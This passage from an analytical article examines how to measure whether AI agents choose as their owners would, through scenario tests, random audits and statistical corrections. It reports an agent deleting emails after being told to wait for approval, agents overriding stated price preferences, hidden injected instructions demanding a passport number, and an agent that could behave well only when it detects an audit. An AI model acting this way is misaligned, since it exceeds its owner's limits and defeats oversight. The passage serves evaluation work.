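The labels can't settle this, because they come from three students, not from owners deciding about their own files and calendars. All three students agreed on only about half of the scenarios. If real owners disagree as much, many scenarios have no single response that is right for every owner. Pochampally acknowledges that the scenarios can't show what real users prefer.

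It is also hard to write pairs that differ in only one respect. On review, 13 of the 24 pairs about costs and reversibility changed something else as well, such as whether the task could succeed. Without the flawed pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol's response to higher costs shrank from 42 points to 12, while Claude Opus 4.8's grew to 100.

A model told about its owner may shift its choices in the right direction but by the wrong amount. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, six models chose between two products for a user with a one-line profile, such as "The user is on a tight budget". Price then dominated the models' choices, and the products' ratings lost most of their influence. An agent that responded this way would pick hotels almost entirely on price for an owner who gives price 40% of the weight. Her one-line profile doesn't state a weight, so the agent would have to ask her or infer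 it from her past choices. Models can also respond too little, as Basu's tests with patients' stated values suggest.

### Judging an action and carrying it out

Pochampally then gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. The models no longer saw a proposed action, but could still ask the user a question at any point. Every model asked less often than it had when judging a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate of asking fell from 47.5% to 4.2%, and Gemini 3.6 Flash's fell from 40.0% to 6.7%.

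The two settings differ in several ways, so the cause is uncertain. The judging task lists asking for permission as a possible answer, which may prompt a model to consider it, while the tool task's instructions never mention permission. Whatever the cause, an agent's questionnaire answers about what it would do are a poor guide to what it will do with its owner's files.

The models' lapses don't reflect a general inability to follow rules. When the scenario included a written policy that settled the matter, the three models Pochampally tested made the right decision at least 97% of the time. So an owner who wants her agent to ask before permanently deleting anything has good reason to tell it so.

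### Features that should not matter

Some changes to a scenario, such as the order in which an agent views two products, should make no difference to any owner. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* uses software called ABxLab, which sits between an agent and an online shop and can alter a page before the agent sees it. With ordinary differences in price and rating, viewing order significantly affected 4 of the 17 models. GPT-4.1 Nano was 89 percentage points more likely to choose a product when it viewed that product first, and Claude 3.5 Haiku was 35 points less likely. When the two products had the same rating, order affected 13 of the models, most of which favoured the second product. Order therefore seems to matter mainly as a tie-breaker, which harms an owner less than if it led the agent to pass over a clearly better product.

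ABxLab can also add a line of text to a product's page, such as "This product is a best seller!" When price and rating were equal, such lines raised GPT-5's chance of choosing a product by an average of 53 percentage points. When price and rating differed as they ordinarily do, the effect was 13 points for GPT-5 and 10 points for a group of 30 people. It isn't obvious that an agent should ignore these lines. The most effective one was a false claim that the product was the top pick of Wirecutter, a review site. The agent had no way to know the claim was false, and many owners would consider such a pick a good reason to choose between otherwise equal kettles. These results show that sellers could influence agents by adding a line of text, but not that owners would have rejected every affected choice.

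Liu's scenarios include a clearer case, hidden instructions that no owner would want her agent to obey. Each negotiation comes in seven versions, and in four of them the other party says something different but makes the same concessions as in a cooperative version. False deadlines and invented company policies had almost no effect on the models' success, but hidden instructions, such as a fake compliance check that demands the owner's passport number, lowered it by 12 points on average.

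An owner's wealth is harder to classify. *Et Tu, Brute?* describes 32 invented users who differ in five respects, including whether they are rich or in financial trouble. All the users made the same requests, such as asking for a flight to a meeting in Chicago, and the agents recommended five options from a fixed list. Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to richer users. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gap, at $198 for flights and $284 a month for health insurance. The models could infer wealth without a financial profile because the users' inboxes contained emails about their money.

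A rich traveller may prefer a better seat, so a more expensive recommendation could be what she would have chosen. The paper accepts this, but points out that it doesn't apply when she has asked for the cheapest flight. Given that request, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to rich users and $128 to poor ones, a gap of $208. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the gap was only about $20. Opus may therefore have used wealth mostly to infer preferences that users hadn't stated, whereas Gemini let it override a stated preference. An exact price limit nearly eliminated the gap for most of the capable models, but not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

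### From failed pairs to a limit on the match rate

A failed pair can put an upper limit on an agent's match rate. Suppose an owner would buy the same kettle whichever page she opened first, but her agent is more likely to choose a kettle it views first, by an amount δ. Let *a* be the probability that it picks her kettle when it views that one first. The probability is then *a* − δ when it views her kettle second. If both orders are equally common,

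match rate = *a* − δ/2, which is at most 1 − δ/2

because *a* can't be more than 1. The same limit applies if the agent favours the second product. For GPT-4.1 Nano, δ is about 0.89, so it could match such an owner at most 56% of the time, when flipping a coin would match her 50% of the time. This rules it out as a faithful shopper without anyone having to ask a single owner what she wants.

For GPT-5, δ was about 0.17, which gives a limit of 92%, but its actual match rate could be anywhere below that. An agent that always bought the cheapest kettle would pass every test of viewing order, best-seller labels and inferred wealth, even if its owner wanted a quiet one. The limit also holds only if the feature being tested doesn't matter to the owner. That is a safe assumption for viewing order, but not for wealth unless she has stated what she wants.

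Failures with invented owners can also show that an agent doesn't choose faithfully, at least for instructions like those in the test. An agent that accepts less than its owner's written minimum hasn't done what she wanted, whether or not she is typical. But the failure rate doesn't carry over to real owners, since agents sometimes succeed with people on tasks where they fail with simulated customers. The pass rate doesn't either, because real owners may be vaguer or less patient. To get a match rate for an actual person from either design, the researcher would have to give her the same scenarios and let her choose.

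## Auditing agents in everyday use

An owner's ordinary reactions to her agent's work give some idea of how well it is doing. She may reject a suggestion, edit a draft, interrupt a task, cancel a booking or return a parcel. These reactions take no extra effort to collect, but they mostly show whether she endorses the agent's choices, and they show even that incompletely. To estimate how often the agent chooses what she would have chosen, a researcher has to pick some of its decisions at random and have her make the same decisions herself.

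### Rejections, edits and interruptions

*AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands* (Broderick, 2026) reports research in which shoppers rejected about six in ten products that AI assistants suggested. The assistants didn't necessarily match the shoppers' own choices the other 40% of the time. A shopper who needs one kettle and is shown five will reject at least four, even if the fifth is exactly what she would have picked. If she is in a hurry and is shown a single mediocre kettle, she may accept it. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many products each shopper saw and what counted as a rejection.

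Edits are more informative because they show what the owner wanted instead. But a simple count of edits treats changing "Best regards" to "Thanks" the same as changing a yes to a no.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how often users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, let it act without approval and how often they interrupt it. Users approve each action unless they change the settings. Newer users let the agent run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

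Experienced users approve an agent's actions automatically more often than beginners do, but they also interrupt it more often, so automatic approval and interruption can't simply be treated as agreement and disagreement. Anthropic suggests that experienced users supervise the agent differently, letting it run and stepping in when it goes wrong. Users who approve every step rarely need to interrupt.

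People also interrupt for reasons unrelated to the agent's choices. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came when the user already had enough help. These shares are approximate because Claude sorted the interruptions into categories. They may also not apply to other kinds of work, since an owner can't check her agent's choice of dentist as easily as a programmer can run code to see whether it works.

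### Why silence is not agreement

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 purchases and its owner returns 30. Counting the other 970 as agreement gives a match rate of 97%. If she would have bought something else in 200 cases, the true rate is 80%, and she kept at least 170 purchases that she would not have chosen.

One reason owners say nothing is that they don't know there was a choice. Peng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Morae*, recorded four blind or low-vision people using a web agent for a week. In 75 of the 576 requests that the agent could have carried out, several options fitted equally well, such as different flavours of sparkling water at the same lowest price, and the agent picked one without asking. Follow-up interviews covered a few of the cases in which the agent had acted without clarifying what the person wanted. In 95% of the cases discussed, participants hadn't realised that there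 were other valid options. Sighted people watching the screen might have noticed more, but an owner who delegates her shopping while she is at work sees as little of the options as these participants did.

Some owners notice a wrong purchase but do nothing, because returning a $6 packet of coffee isn't worth the trip. An owner may also stop using the agent, and she may not have complained in her last weeks of use.

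People may also accept an assistant's advice without saying so. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) examined 67 episodes in which people sought advice about buying something. The assistants offered options, places to buy or conditional preferences in 52 of them, but the conversations seldom recorded what the person decided. The person may decide later, somewhere else. *Straight to the Product* (2026) linked people's conversations with AI assistants to their browsing at twenty large retailers. On days when people looked at product pages at a store the assistant had named, they viewed a product from their own conversation 44% of the time, compared with 1.5% for a product from a comparable stranger's conversation. The store's records would show only that they had arrived from a search engine.

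A completed purchase doesn't prove that the owner agreed with the choice. *Shoppers burned by bad AI recommendations* (Walk-Morris, 2026) describes a survey by the company SmartCustomer in which some shoppers regretted following an AI's advice.

### Decisions that agents refer to their owners

Some agents ask their owners to make certain decisions, and a researcher could compare these real choices with the agent's. Peng, Li and colleagues built one called Morae. At each step of a task, a language model generates questions about what might be unclear, such as whether several products fit the request, and then answers them. If something is unclear and the agent has gathered enough detail for an informed decision, it pauses and presents the options to the user.

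Morae was tested on 128 tasks in which the user's preference was unclear and 128 in which it was clear. Morae made 69.8% of the pauses that human annotators considered necessary, and 59.7% of its pauses were necessary. The decisions it referred to the owner therefore include many that didn't need the owner and leave out almost a third of those that did.

The decisions an agent refers to its owner would not be representative even if it detected unclear cases perfectly, because it would then refer all of the unclear decisions and none of the clear ones. Suppose an agent faces 1,000 decisions and refers 100 of them, recording its own best guess before it asks. If its guesses match the owner's choices in 50 of those 100, and it also matches her choices in 810 of the 900 decisions it makes alone, its overall match rate is 86%, compared with 50% for the referred decisions.

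Now suppose the agent wrongly believes she prefers window seats, and so gets 200 more of those 900 decisions wrong. Its overall match rate falls to 66%, but its match rate on referred decisions is still 50%, because it is confident about window seats and never asks about them. Referred decisions are therefore least useful for finding mistakes that an agent makes with confidence.

An agent can also raise its match rate on the decisions it makes itself by referring more of the hard ones to its owner. Researchers should therefore report the share of decisions it refers alongside its match rate on the rest. An agent that asks its owner about half of her groceries isn't saving her much work, even if it matches her choices on 95% of the others.

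### Choosing decisions at random

A random audit avoids this bias because neither the agent nor the owner decides which choices to check. It could work as follows:

1. A program outside the agent registers each decision as it arises and gives it a known chance of an audit, such as one in ten. The program makes the draw before the agent starts work.
2. The agent works as usual, without knowing whether the decision is up for audit. When it is ready to act, the program records its choice, saves the menu and holds back the action.
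3. The owner sees the same menu in random order, with no sign of the agent's pick. She chooses an option or "none of these".
4. The program records her choice and carries it out.

The program should sample requests and incoming messages instead of completed purchases, because a sample of purchases would miss every occasion on which the agent bought nothing or left an email unanswered. It should also hide which cases it selects from the agent, because an agent that could recognise an audit might follow its owner's preferences only during audits.

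Carrying out the owner's choice gives her a reason to choose carefully, as the cash payments did in the lottery experiment. After recording her choice, the program could also show her the agent's choice and let her switch. Her first choice would then count towards the match rate and her final choice towards endorsement.

Because the owner sees everything the agent found, the audit measures how often the agent makes the choice she would make with that information. It doesn't test the agent's search very well. If the agent never looked at her usual airline, the airline is missing from her list too, and the audit reveals the omission only if she answers "none of these." To measure what she would have chosen on her own, the researcher could start some audits with an empty search box.

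Owners will skip some audits, probably when they are busy or the menu is long. Suppose an owner answers 100 of 120 audits and the agent matches 80 of her answers. The match rate is 80% for the audits she answered, but for all 120 it could be anywhere from 67%, if the agent would have failed every skipped audit, to 83%, if it would have passed them all. Dropping the skipped audits without mentioning them would bring back the selection bias that choosing audits at random was meant to prevent.

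### How many audits are enough

With a match rate of *m* and *n* randomly chosen audits, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(*m*(1 − *m*)/*n*)

At a match rate of 80%, the margin of error is 7.8 percentage points with 100 audits and 3.9 with 400. Halving the margin takes four times as many audits, so a margin of 2 points would take about 1,540. In the lottery experiment, past choices were a better guide than written instructions by 3 points. A researcher who audited two agents 100 times each would usually miss a difference that small.

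A company could collect 400 audits quickly by asking 40 owners for ten each, but they would be less informative than the formula implies. Some owners are easier to match than others, so ten answers from one person partly repeat the same information. If a tenth of the variation in matching comes from differences between owners, the 400 audits provide about as much information as 210 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 3.9 to 5.4 points.

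An owner may want to audit a larger share of costly decisions than of routine ones. Suppose her agent makes 1,000 routine decisions a year, such as grocery orders and short replies, and 200 costly ones, such as flight bookings and appliance purchases. If she audits 6% of the routine decisions and 30% of the costly ones, that comes to ten audits a month.

| | Decisions | Audits | Matches | Match rate | Margin of error |
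|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 1,000 | 60 | 51 | 85% | 9 points |
| Costly | 200 | 60 | 36 | 60% | 10 points |
| All, weighted | 1,200 | 120 | – | 81% | 7.5 points |

The agent matched 87 of the 120 audited choices, or 72.5%, but that figure overweights the costly decisions, which make up half of the audits and only a sixth of the year's decisions. Each audit of a routine decision represents about 17 decisions and each audit of a costly one about 3, so the estimated match rate for the whole year is (1,000 × 85% + 200 × 60%)/1,200, or 81%. This is inverse propensity weighting again, but here the researcher knows the probabilities because the program set them.

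The margins in the table are a little smaller than the formula gives, because the audits cover a noticeable share of a limited number of decisions. If a share *f* has been audited, the margin is the formula's result multiplied by √(1 − *f*).

If the owner had audited every decision with the same 10% probability, the overall margin would have been slightly better, at 6.7 points. But she would have audited only about 20 costly decisions, and the margin for those would have been about 20 points, too wide to tell her much about how well the agent books flights. She might also care more about money than about the number of decisions. If costly purchases account for 80% of her spending, the agent matched her choices for roughly 65% of the money she spent.

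### Correcting predictions with a few real answers

Since an owner can answer only so many audits, it is tempting to have a language model predict the rest of her answers. For each decision, the model would use her history to guess whether she would have chosen what the agent chose. The predictions alone can't be trusted, but the audits show how far off they are. Prediction-powered inference uses this to correct them. In its simplest form,

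match rate = predicted rate on unaudited decisions + (actual rate − predicted rate on audited decisions)

Suppose there are 1,000 unaudited decisions and 100 audited ones, all drawn at random from the same year. The model predicts a match in 90% of the unaudited decisions. For the audited ones, the predictions and the owner's answers compare as follows.

| | Agent matched her | Agent did not match her | Total |
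|---|---|---|---|
| Model predicted a match | 76 | 12 | 88 |
| Model predicted no match | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

The model predicted 88 matches where there were 78, so its predictions are ten points too high. Subtracting ten points from 90% gives an estimate of 80%. This is higher than the 78% from the audits alone because the model predicted a lower match rate for the audited decisions than for the others, which suggests that the audited decisions happened to be slightly harder.

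A fuller version of the formula gives the predictions a weight λ between 0 and 1:

match rate = λ × (predicted rate, unaudited) + (actual rate, audited) − λ × (predicted rate, audited)

When λ is 0, the estimate is just the audit result. When λ is 1, the formula is the same as the simple one. The best value of λ depends on how well the predictions separate matches from mismatches. In this example it is about 0.63, which gives an estimate of 79%.

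The possible gain in precision depends on ρ, the correlation between the predictions and the real results. With *n* audited and *N* unaudited decisions, the variance of the estimate can fall by at most

ρ²/(1 + *n*/*N*)

Here ρ is about 0.55, so the variance can fall by 27%. The margin of error shrinks from 8.1 to 6.9 points, as if the owner had answered about 137 audits instead of 100.

The audits correct for a model that always overestimates the match rate by ten points, but a model that can't tell matches from mismatches adds nothing, even if its average is accurate. This could happen if the same model both chose for the owner and predicted her choices. It would probably predict that she would have chosen whatever it chose, so the predicted match rate would be 100% everywhere. The formula would then give 100% + 78% − 100% = 78%, which is just the audit result.

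### Digital twins as substitutes for human answers

*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* tested how much precision digital twins add in practice. It used 12 psychological experiments, each comparing people in two conditions, and twins from the Twin-2K-500 data. For each experiment, it checked whether the twins could predict which people would answer above or below the average for their condition.

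In most of the 12 experiments, the correlation was too low to reduce the variance much. The median was 0.028, and ten of the correlations were below 0.10. The highest was 0.26, which could reduce the variance by at most 6.7%, equivalent to recruiting about 7% more people.

The twins sometimes reproduced an experiment's overall result even when they were no use for predicting individuals' answers. In one experiment, the way a problem was worded shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' answers by 0.94, but the correlation between people's answers and their twins' was 0.003. A researcher who compared only the averages would have thought the twins were good substitutes.

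The study also simulated researchers who had recruited only 90% of the people they needed and used twins to make up the difference. Twins can replace a given share of human answers only if the squared correlation, ρ², is larger than that share, so replacing 10% requires a correlation of at least 0.32. None of the experiments reached that level, and the twins failed to make up the difference in any of the 500 simulations of each experiment. By the same rule, a model would need a correlation above 0.71 to replace half of an owner's audits.

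The twins in these experiments ran on GPT-4.1-mini, and most of the tasks had little to do with the personal facts the twins received. A second, more favorable test used newer models and questions about how Democrats and Republicans view each other, which a person's party should help predict. GPT-5.4 had the highest average correlation, at 0.22. Across the models, the predictions reduced the variance of the results by at most 6.9%, and only when the researchers used the complete data to set the predictions' weight. When they had to estimate the weight from a small sample, as they would in practice, the predictions often made the results less precise.

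Predictions might work better for audits, because an auditor's model has to identify decisions where the agent is likely to be wrong about one person, whereas the twins had to identify unusual people. Some of these decisions are easy to recognise, because an agent is more likely to differ from its owner when two hotels are nearly equal than when one is plainly better. Only a trial with real owners could show how high the correlation is. Until then, it would be unwise to plan fewer audits on the assumption that a model can predict the rest.

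### What audits cost and what they miss

Audits use up some of the attention that delegation was meant to save. Ten blind or low-vision people took 129 seconds per task with Morae, compared with 56 seconds with a basic agent that seldom asked them anything. Peng, Li and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the time people spent making choices. If each audit added the same amount of time, 120 audits would take an owner about two and a half hours a year, and auditing all 1,200 decisions would take about 25 hours. Auditing the choice of a flight from dozens of alternatives would take longer than Morae's tasks, which included adding the highest-rated beer to a shopping cart.

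Being asked can also change what an owner chooses. Participants' choices varied much more with Morae than with the other agents, but this is partly because the other agents often chose for them, so it doesn't show that the pauses changed anyone's taste. Still, an owner who has compared 14 hotels for an audit may start to care about quiet rooms, or give her agent clearer instructions the next time. Her audited decisions would then no longer be typical of an owner who is never audited. A researcher could test for this by assigning some owners to frequent audits and others to rare ones, then comparing their choices on similar menus six months later.

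Small samples often miss rare errors. If an agent makes a serious mistake in one decision out of 1,000, there is a 90% chance that 100 random audits will find no serious mistakes. It would take about 3,000 audits to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its programming interface are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If the same were true of a personal agent's decisions, there would be a 38% chance that 120 evenly spread audits would include no irreversible ones.

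Genasci Smith and colleagues recount a case from February 2026 in which a security researcher at Meta told her agent to recommend emails for deletion and wait for her approval. It deleted emails from her inbox anyway. For errors like this, blocking the action makes more sense than estimating how often it happens. The block has to be outside the agent, since she had already told this agent to wait.

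Finally, an agent's match rate can change over time, because preferences drift and companies update their models. Suppose the rate is 85% in the first half of the year and 75% in the second. The annual figure of 80% wouldn't show the drop. Even if the owner compared the two halves, with 60 audits in each, the margin of error on the difference would be about 14 points, so the owner couldn't be confident that the agent had got worse. Corrections to a model's predictions can also go out of date, because an error measured in January may be larger or smaller by June.

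Saved menus help identify why agreement has declined. The researcher can show the owner an old menu again and run the updated agent on it, using only the information available at the time. If the owner repeats her earlier choices and the agent doesn't, the update is the likely cause. If the agent repeats its choices and the owner doesn't, her preferences may have changed, although some reversals would occur even if they hadn't.
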